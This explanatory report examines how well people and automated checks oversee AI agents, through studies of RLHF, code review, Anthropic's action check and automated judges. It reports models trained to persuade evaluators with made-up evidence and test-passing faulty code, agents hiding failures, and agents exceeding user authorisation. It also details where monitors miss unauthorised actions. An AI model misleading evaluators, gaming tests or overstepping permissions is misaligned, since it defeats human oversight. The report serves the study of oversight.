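The evaluators judged outputs from a model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model if its code passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

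| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Wen and colleagues report the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, so the catch rates here are 100% minus their figures. Training the model raised approval of its outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved their correctness. In one version of the reading task, evaluators misjudged the trained model's outputs more than half the time.

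Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its made-up evidence was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, though one such program passed only 27% of the dataset's own tests.

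Evaluators already missed 30% to 47% of the wrong outputs before training, when the model had only learned to imitate examples. Since everyone on a task had the same time limit and a similar background, the experiment can't show how much evaluators would have improved with more time or expertise.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs in the training may explain much of the change. In the reading task, the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. They estimate that this left 86–88% of the examples without enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn the right answer, and the reward model could only reward arguments that sounded right.

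Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general preferences, this time with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had fallen. Missing information therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning may explain why the reward hacking disappeared.

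They didn't repeat the human evaluation, the other version of the reading task, or the programming experiment. The programming experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on length may have encouraged dense programs.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limits as realistic because people who judge outputs in practice also lack time and information. This defence is reasonable for a reward model that can't see the story. It is less convincing for the model that writes the answers, because developers would normally avoid training it on questions it can't answer.

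The bugs don't undermine the measurements of the evaluators. People missed most of the trained model's wrong answers in the reading task, whatever had made those answers persuasive. It is still uncertain how often ordinary RLHF produces a model whose wrong answers are this persuasive. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products that learned from users' reactions.

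### Accepting the agent's suggestion

More time wouldn't prevent every mistake, because automation bias can lead people to accept a suggestion even when they have enough information to reject it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. An approval prompt encourages this, because the engineer sees the agent's command before she has thought about what she would do.

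Automation bias may explain why most participants in the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju trusted the flawed currency plan, but some may not have noticed the mistake.

Experienced people take shortcuts too. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar's team assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time and are often right. But METR's maintainers often did not accept code that had passed its tests, so a reviewer who checks only the test results could miss many problems.

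### More work than people can review

Agents can also produce more work than reviewers have time to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of new pull requests as written by AI.

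The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before the growth | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
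| Reviewed automatically by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without human review.

Tired reviewers were only part of the cause, because late in the period the company also began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. A reviewer may also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Reviewers didn't seem to approve AI-written changes more easily than others. After adjusting for size, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to being merged into the shared code than other changes by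 the same author in the same month.

The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed fairly stable, falling from 91% to 85%. The share that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. The decrease in reverts is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because we would expect more reverts if weaker review had suddenly let through many obviously broken changes.

The merge rate partly measures how willing reviewers are to approve changes, so a high rate isn't evidence that they caught the bad ones. A team that approved everything would also have a high merge rate. Reverts miss some bad changes too, because someone has to notice a problem and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Code that is hard to maintain may never be reverted.

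He, Agarwal and colleagues also report a possible sign of trouble. They estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones written by AI, but they found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. The researchers had no reference labels for the changes, so they couldn't measure what share of faults either the people or the automated reviewers caught.

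### Losing the skill to supervise

Reviewers may also become less capable as they hand over more work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, operators lose more of their skills and their awareness of what is happening as an automated system becomes more capable. This leaves them least prepared for the rare, difficult situations in which they are most needed.

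After her agent has cleaned up the database for a year, for example, the engineer may no longer remember which tables the billing software reads. If the agent then proposes to delete a table she doesn't recognize, deciding whether to approve is harder than most of the decisions she made when she did the work herself, and she knows less about the database than she did then. A colleague who has only used the agent may never have learned enough to decide.

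Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this problem worse. The user has to pursue her own goal while supervising, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than she can follow them. She mostly watches, but sometimes she must suddenly understand the whole situation well enough to intervene.

They support this with research on skill loss in other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity. The argument is plausible, but writing an essay is very different from checking a database command, and developers' accounts don't measure how many mistakes they miss. A more direct test would compare the share of mistakes the same reviewers catch before and after months of working with an agent, using equally difficult mistakes each time.

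### When approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop between careless approval and training that starts when a tired reviewer approves too quickly. In a study by He, Agarwal and colleagues, human review became thinner as the amount of work grew. This is consistent with that first step, but they didn't measure whether reviewers were tired or whether they approved more bad changes.

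The developer then treats her approval as a success and trains on it. Companies train on users' reactions, as Cursor does with its agent, but it's rarely clear how much weight they give a quick approval compared with, say, whether the user later undoes the work.

Training on approvals can favour an agent that does worse work but presents it better. Suppose one version of the database agent does 5% of its clean-ups badly and writes plain reports. Reviewers catch 60% of its bad clean-ups and wrongly reject 10% of its good ones, so they approve 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 87.5% of its work.

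Another version does a bad clean-up 10% of the time but writes polished summaries. Reviewers catch 30% of its bad clean-ups and wrongly reject 2% of its good ones, so they approve 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 95.2% of its clean-ups. If approval is the reward, training favours this version, even though reviewers let through 7 bad clean-ups for every 100 it does, compared with 2 for the version with plain reports.

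The experiment by Wen and colleagues came closest to measuring this step. After a model was trained with rewards that imitated people's judgement, people caught its errors less often. But the bugs that Chandna and colleagues found make it hard to say how strong the effect would be in normal training.

The loop is complete only if the more persuasive agent makes people less careful in later reviews, which would make the next round of training data worse. Wen and colleagues found that people judged the trained model's outputs less accurately, but they didn't test whether this made people less careful afterwards. The full loop, over several rounds of approval and training, remains a conjecture. Developers could also notice the loop and stop it, as Cursor did when its agent began asking too many questions.

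Mitchell and colleagues also describe how an agent might learn which failures people are unlikely to inspect. They cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or by substituting one source for another without saying so. This research shows that agents can hide failures, but not that careless approvals taught them to.

### Could people adapt, or would better tools be enough?

One objection is that these effects are modest and temporary, because people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete and may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as the work proceeds. They also point to the reports of lost attention and the research on brain connectivity, and argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up.

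People may still be able to adapt to agents, even though agents differ from search engines. Anthropic's data on its coding agent suggest that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, but the data don't show whether they catch more mistakes. Because agents change quickly, a reviewer's experience with an old agent's errors may become less useful, though the newer agent may also make fewer errors. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the number of reviews with comments per reviewer hardly changed, so there was little sign that reviewers had learned to examine more work in depth.

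Others argue that clearer explanations and better records of the agent's actions would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that people rarely read explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and convincing ones can increase misplaced trust. A better interface also won't help much if the reviewer is exhausted or doesn't understand the work.

This reply is strong against tools that give people more to read, but weaker against tools that leave them less to judge, such as a program that blocks any deletion without a backup. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their proposals, so the disagreement is mostly about whether tools are enough. They also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, which could make some of their own remedies hard to adopt.

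A more ambitious objection is that training on human preferences will eventually align agents so well with what people want that close supervision becomes unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that current rules require oversight anyway. A legal requirement doesn't show that oversight works. Their better argument is that if people prefer fluent, agreeable outputs that make them less sceptical, training on those preferences will teach agents to keep producing them. They would therefore train agents on people's approvals only if developers also checked those approvals against an independent measure of how well people were overseeing the agent.

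## Who catches more dangerous actions, a person or an automated check?

One independent way to measure how well people oversee an agent is to plant a dangerous command among ordinary ones and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic reported such an experiment in August 2026, when it made its automated action check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. A later release extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

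### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

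The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check stopped 800 commands that the testers missed, and the testers stopped 6 that the check missed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The margin of error on each catch rate is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. Adding the testers as a second reviewer would have raised the share of commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 commands). The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the check missed. At their overall catch rate, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that were hard for the check were probably hard for people too.

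Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. The testers' attention seems to have faded, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who click quickly also get through more prompts, so differences between testers may explain some of the decline.

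The experiment gives no false alarm rate for either people or the check. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% but been unusable. The case for the check therefore also depends on how rarely it blocks acceptable actions, which Anthropic measured separately.

### Do real users behave like the testers?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of single actions, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading.

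A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers approve requests out of fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI, in which a second agent replaces the user as reviewer when a coding agent requests permission to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work freely. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of requests, even though it doesn't tire as a person does.

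The 39% rejection rate for plans is a little more informative, but people also have more information when they review a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in real products show one raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes contain the most information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear, so even a careful reader could have approved it. A few reports fall into both groups.

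The steps people take to avoid prompts are better evidence of inattention. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did so more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users of agents both hear about more incidents and face more approval prompts.

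Real users might catch more or less than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, whereas the engineer could lose her customers' records, so she might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also ran the experiment on its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It hasn't described how it chose the dangerous commands. A check with rules against mass deletion and leaking data will do well on a test made up mostly of those actions, even if the developer chose the commands in good faith.

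### When people pay attention

Anthropic compared its check with the way people typically answer prompts, not with someone who has set aside time to review an action. People did much better in two small studies where they had reason to pay attention.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. For example, a user tells an agent to send the auditor summary totals only, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

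With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. That share fell to 32.5% when they could also read the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps, and to 24.2% when the same facts were organised around what the action would do. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Participants also became slower and stricter. With the organised display, the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and the false alarm rate was 14.2% instead of 8.3%.

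Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They may have allowed some because they disagreed about what counts as overreach. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was one of the seven but which many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they blocked 68%.

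| Study and display | Bad actions | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one command | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not given |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 6 of 12 | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| Yan, plain description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |

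The proportion of bad actions probably explains much of the difference. Someone who sees a bad request every minute or so soon learns to look for them. Real users may approve dozens of harmless commands before a dangerous one appears, so Anthropic's experiment is more realistic in this respect. But the other two studies show that people's catch rate can differ from 13.6%, depending on what they can see and how many bad actions they expect.

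Yan also tested a version in which a model reviewed each action first and sent the doubtful ones to a person. The model flagged all 7 overreaching actions, but people then approved them 46% of the time. The model's review therefore gave little protection, because it could only ask a person to decide. Claude Code's check instead blocks the action and lets the agent look for a safer way to continue. It goes back to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

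### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and included only accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

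Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least this severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence is useful because it concerns real work, but it is weaker than the experiment, since users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People may keep manual approval for their riskiest systems, as Anthropic advises, which would make manual review look worse than it is. They may also turn on the automated check for longer tasks, where more can go wrong, which would make the check look worse than it is.

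The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can differ even when harm is equally common in both groups. Suppose there were 10,000 manual and 10,000 automatic sessions, and 6 in each group contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged the 6 harmful manual sessions along with 94 harmless ones, the manual share would be 6%. If it flagged the 6 harmful automatic sessions along with 244 harmless ones, the automatic share would be 2.4%.

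The grading is also uncertain, because the model that graded the sessions may overlook the same kinds of harm as the check, and so miss some of the cases the check let through. Having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each one used would help settle this.

### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic's engineering account of March 2026 gives error rates for an earlier version of the check. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, so a session with 300 such actions would have about one false alarm. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial cases in which an agent sent sensitive data outside the company.

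The check also missed 17% (about nine) of Anthropic's 52 real examples of agents going beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. People had caught all 52, so the set includes no harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the check may do better or worse on those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted by the user. For instance, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, the check counted that request as consent to overwrite the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

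This weakness matters most when instructions are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the check in April 2026 on AmPermBench, a benchmark they built. In its 128 prompts, a user asks an agent to cancel computing jobs, delete old files, delete branches of code or restart services. The user's purpose is always clear, but the prompt may not specify which items the agent should act on. The researchers listed in advance what the agent had permission to change, and a model compared 253 of the agent's actions with those lists. The model's judgments agreed well with a person's on a sample of 50 (κ = 0.82).

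The check missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions. The published counts allow a fuller breakdown:

| | Unauthorised | Missed | Authorised | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the check examined | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits it didn't examine | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

Nearly half of the misses were edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic's check let these through without examining them because developers can review and undo them later. That is reasonable for source code, but some of the files in the benchmark recorded which jobs and stored objects existed, so editing a file could have the same effect as a deletion command.

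The check still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did examine, so coverage is only part of the explanation. The kind of judgement required probably explains more. A command to erase a whole database is obviously dangerous, but whether the agent may drop one table whose name begins with "tmp" depends on who still uses the table, which the command doesn't show. To keep the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision, Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. It may therefore never receive evidence that the table belongs to someone else.

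The automated check missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions in the tasks with the narrowest scope and 77.6% in those with the broadest. Ji and colleagues suspect that the check responds more to how much a command affects than to whether the user authorised its target, though the mix of tasks also accounts for some of the trend.

The 81% and 11% miss rates can both be right because Anthropic tested clearly dangerous commands, while Ji and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which permission was unclear. Ji and colleagues warn against applying their figure to ordinary use. Their tasks were artificial, they tested only one agent model, and Anthropic has revised the check since April.

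AmPermBench also had no human reviewers, so it shows that the check is poor at this kind of judgement but not that people are better. A stranger reading the same command would have no more information than the check has, but the engineer might know that the billing team still needs the table, if she reads the prompt.

### What follows for someone using an agent

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, responded the day after Anthropic announced the new default. He fully accepted that an automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about deliberate attacks, and said he would put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

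Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a company's customers depend on. In March it said that the automated check could not simply replace careful human review of such changes, and that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviewed every action carefully.

This advice fits the evidence, even though the company's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. The testers were answering one prompt among many. An engineer who stops to review a single change to her live database knows that it matters and can look up what it will affect. That puts her closer to the participants with the most information in the study by Hossain and colleagues, who still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

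### What a clean approval record proves

The same catch rates determine how much a manager can learn from an agent's past. Suppose the engineer's agent has taken 300 actions, and someone reviewed each one without flagging any harm. That record proves little if the reviewer was unlikely to notice a harmful action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

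Let *h* be the share of the agent's actions that are harmful and *s* the reviewer's catch rate. Each action then has a probability of *h* × *s* of being harmful and getting flagged, and the chance of no flags in *n* actions is

(1 − *h* × *s*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on *h* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. A higher rate of harm would have produced at least one flag more than 95% of the time. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

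*h* ≤ 3 / (*n* × *s*)

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Bound after 300 clean actions | Clean actions needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | A perfect reviewer | 1.0% | 300 |
| 89% | The check, planted commands | 1.1% | about 340 |
| 75.8% | People with organised evidence | 1.3% | about 400 |
| 19.0% | The check, AmPermBench | 5.3% | about 1,600 |
| 13.6% | Testers, planted commands | 7.4% | about 2,200 |
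| 5% | Testers after 50 or more prompts | 20% | about 6,000 |

If the reviewer catches harmful actions at the testers' rate, up to 7.4% of the 300 actions, or 22, could have been harmful. The reviewer would be expected to catch about three of those 22, but would have a 5% chance of catching none. At the check's catch rate on the same commands, the upper bound is 1.1%, or about three actions. If the reviewer approves everything, even a million approvals put no upper bound on the share of actions that are harmful.

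These are upper bounds rather than estimates, because an agent that never does harm would also have a clean record. A manager may have other reasons to think the agent is safe.

The formula assumes that every action has the same chance of being harmful and that one harmful action doesn't make another more likely. But an agent's mistakes often come in runs, for example when it misunderstands a goal and then carries out twenty commands based on the misunderstanding. Then 300 actions provide much less evidence than the formula assumes, and counting whole tasks would be safer.

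It also assumes a steady catch rate, which people don't have. If a reviewer caught 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the next 250, the average would be 7%, and the bound would rise to about 14%.

The catch rate is the least certain part, because the figures of 13.6% and 89% come from planted commands that were clearly dangerous and may not carry over to the mistakes an agent makes on its own. If most of those mistakes are about unclear permission, the check's result on AmPermBench may be a better guide than its result in Anthropic's experiment, and the bound would be 5.3% instead of 1.1%. The bound also holds only while the agent and its tasks stay the same.

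Even the lower bound may be too high. If 1.1% of actions were harmful, the chance of at least one in the next hundred would be about two in three. That may be acceptable for edits the engineer can undo, but not for deletions from a database without a backup.

She can learn more from the same 300 actions by checking their results. Suppose she compares the customer table with an old backup and finds every real customer still there. She would probably have noticed almost any wrongful deletion this way, so the catch rate for deletions is close to 100%, however carelessly someone clicked through the prompts. The comparison wouldn't show whether the agent had also sent a copy of the table to the wrong person.

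## How closely do automated judges match human experts?

The engineer can compare her customer table with a backup, but a developer with ten thousand recorded clean-ups can't ask a person to examine each one. When Wang and colleagues built OSWorld-Pro, a benchmark of computer tasks, an annotator took 5 to 20 hours per task to label an agent's steps. The best automated judge they tested cost about 80 cents per task. Unlike a check that blocks commands before they run, a judge scores finished attempts, so its mistakes don't delete anything directly. But they can affect which agent a developer trusts and which behaviour training rewards.

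### How a judge scores a trajectory

An automated judge is usually a general-purpose language model with a long prompt. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside et al., 2026) tests agents that operate a simulated iPhone. Its judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, receives the user's request, the agent's actions, a screenshot from before each action, a final screenshot, the agent's answer and a rubric of 4 to 13 criteria. For each criterion, it decides whether there is clear evidence that the agent met it and gives a reason. It also decides whether the agent achieved the whole goal.

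For the database clean-up, the rubric's criteria might be that the agent made a backup, merged the duplicates, kept every real customer and reported the deletions correctly. The developer then has to combine the verdicts. If the developer averages them, an agent that meets three of the four criteria scores 75%, even if the one it missed was keeping every real customer.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by requiring an agent to meet every criterion. It tests agents that use software tools to act on photos, documents and screenshots. The judge checks whether the main action succeeded, details such as names and dates were right, the agent used its tools validly, it avoided side effects, and the information it reported was accurate. The judge may rely on the results of tool calls and the state of the database, but not on the agent's own claims, including a claim that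 it has finished.

A third design separates finding the evidence from judging it. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web agents' answers rest on what the agents saw. Its judge first lists the text and visual details in the screenshots, without deciding whether the agent succeeded. It then matches those details to the agent's claims and to a human-written list of things the agent needed to check. Finally, it decides whether the matched details support the claims and show that the agent made the necessary checks.

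Separating the stages greatly improved agreement with people. Given the extracted evidence, the judge agreed with them 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the length of the trajectory. When the same model judged the same trajectories directly from screenshots, agreement was 58% to 72%. However, the later stages can't recover anything the first stage overlooks. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the list left out the relevant details, so the later stages couldn't confirm it.

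Newer models may need less of this help. Wang and colleagues first asked their judge about each pair of step and subgoal separately, which would take about 500 questions for an average task. They eventually sent the whole trajectory in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests of that size, so the team couldn't compare judges from different companies.

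### Judging the final state or each step

A program can often check the final state without a judge. Ma and colleagues compare the changes an agent made to the simulated apps with the changes they expected, and give partial credit for a near match. Among attempts that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on this measure, 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude 4.5 Opus's failed the judge's five criteria. In these failed attempts, the agent had usually done the main thing the user wanted but got a detail wrong or made an extra change.

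Part of that gap comes from the partial credit. A stricter program could also reject a message to the wrong person. But some failures don't show up in the final state. Nam and colleagues describe an agent that had to find out what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent confidently attributed a statement to WebMD that had never appeared on its screen. The page it had reached showed only loosely related search results, such as one about "Diabetes Burnout".

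Such answers were common. An agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash appeared to complete 83.2% of the tasks, but it had seen the necessary evidence and kept its claims within that evidence in only 48.6%. In 12.7%, it had missed necessary evidence altogether. Three people reviewed all 27 trajectories the judge had put in this last group, and all three agreed with the judge on 25. Their agreement supports the judge's findings of missing evidence, but it doesn't show how many similar cases the judge missed.

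Checking an agent's steps can also show how far it got. If an agent fails before producing the final file, a check of that file scores it zero, whether it failed at the first subgoal or the ninth. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

It matters how much of the trajectory the judge is given when it assesses a step. Jang and colleagues compared their usual judge with one that assessed each step in a separate request and was given only one screenshot, the action and the agent's reasoning. A criterion counted as met if the second judge accepted it at any step.

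| Compared with human verdicts on 128 trajectories | Whole-trajectory judge | Per-step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on success | 89% | 80% |
| Kappa on success | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Unmet criteria it accepted as met | 79 | 188 |

The rule for combining verdicts helps explain why the per-step judge was so lenient. If the judge had a 2% chance of wrongly accepting an unmet criterion at each step, the chance of at least one such mistake over 40 independent steps would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The rule also never withdraws credit for a criterion, so an agent that made a backup at step 5 and deleted it at step 30 would still get credit. The per-step judge was also given the agent's reasoning, which the other judge's prompt doesn't include, and that may have made it more lenient.

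The OSWorld-Pro judge also gives a verdict on every step, but only after receiving the whole trajectory. Its verdicts on whether the agent had completed a subgoal were right 94.1% of the time, nearly as often as a second person's (95.6%). Step-level judging can therefore work well, at least for deciding what an agent has completed, if the judge also has the steps before and after the one it is judging.

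### Agreement on agents' work

The four studies use different measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| Study | Trajectories | People | Judge | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, OSWorld-Pro | 305, labelled step by step | 25 annotators and reviewers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Macro-F1 of 82.0 | Macro-F1 of 95.4; kappa of 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues, MM-ToolSandBox | 100 | Three experts, each judging all 100 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86%, kappa of 0.71 | 89%, kappa of 0.78 |
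| Jang and colleagues, iOSWorld | 128 | Four annotators, who divided them up | GPT-5.4 Mini | 89%, kappa of 0.77 | Not measured |
| Nam and colleagues, EVIDENT | 126 | Human annotators | Qwen3-VL-235B | 91%, kappa of 0.86 | 96% on what evidence a task requires, not on verdicts |

Macro-F1 is useful when one answer is much more common than the other. For each answer, the F1 score combines precision, the share of the judge's uses of that answer that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds:

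F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". People considered about 85% of the steps in OSWorld-Pro feasible, so a judge that always answered "yes" would agree with them about 85% of the time. Its F1 would be about 92 for "yes" but 0 for "no", so its macro-F1 would be only about 46.

MM-ToolSandBox offers the clearest comparison with people, because three experts independently judged every trajectory with the same information as the automated judge and without seeing its verdicts. The judge had 86% agreement with the majority of the experts, close to the 89% agreement between individual experts. This comparison slightly favours the judge, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. The judge would probably have agreed a little less with one expert at a time.

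In iOSWorld, the automated judge's kappa with each of the four human annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92. Some annotators may have been more careful than others, or some may have had harder trajectories, but we can't tell because only one person judged each trajectory.

EVIDENT has the highest kappa of the three studies that report one for the judge, partly because kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Based on its figures, the judge and the annotators would have agreed by chance only about 36% of the time, compared with about 52% in MM-ToolSandBox and iOSWorld, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa in EVIDENT.

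### Agreement on professional work

Two OpenAI studies from 2025 compare automated graders with professionals who judged the same kind of work. HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models respond in conversations about health, using criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 judged whether responses met these criteria, and where physicians had judged the same criteria, its verdicts agreed with theirs with a macro-F1 of about 71. It agreed with physicians' verdicts more closely than the average physician did in five of the seven areas tested, and more closely than the lowest-scoring third of physicians did in all seven.

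GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with an expert about 66% of the time, while two experts agreed about 71% of the time. OpenAI didn't consider the grader reliable enough to replace the experts.

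Both graders agreed with humans almost as often as humans agreed with each other, but that rate was modest. Two experts who disagree on 29% of comparisons may have different priorities, such as accuracy and presentation. A grader can agree with them nearly as often as they agree with each other and still often disagree with either one. Neither study asked the grader to follow an agent's actions, so the results apply more to judging a finished report than to judging how the agent wrote it.

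GDPval-AA, a successor to GDPval from the company Artificial Analysis, relies on a model as the judge. Wang and colleagues cite it as an example of an evaluation that can use only some of the strongest available models as judges.

### Strict and lenient judges

Agreement hides whether a judge tends to pass bad work or fail good work. With people's verdicts as the reference labels, the published counts give catch rates and false alarm rates for several judges in two of the studies:

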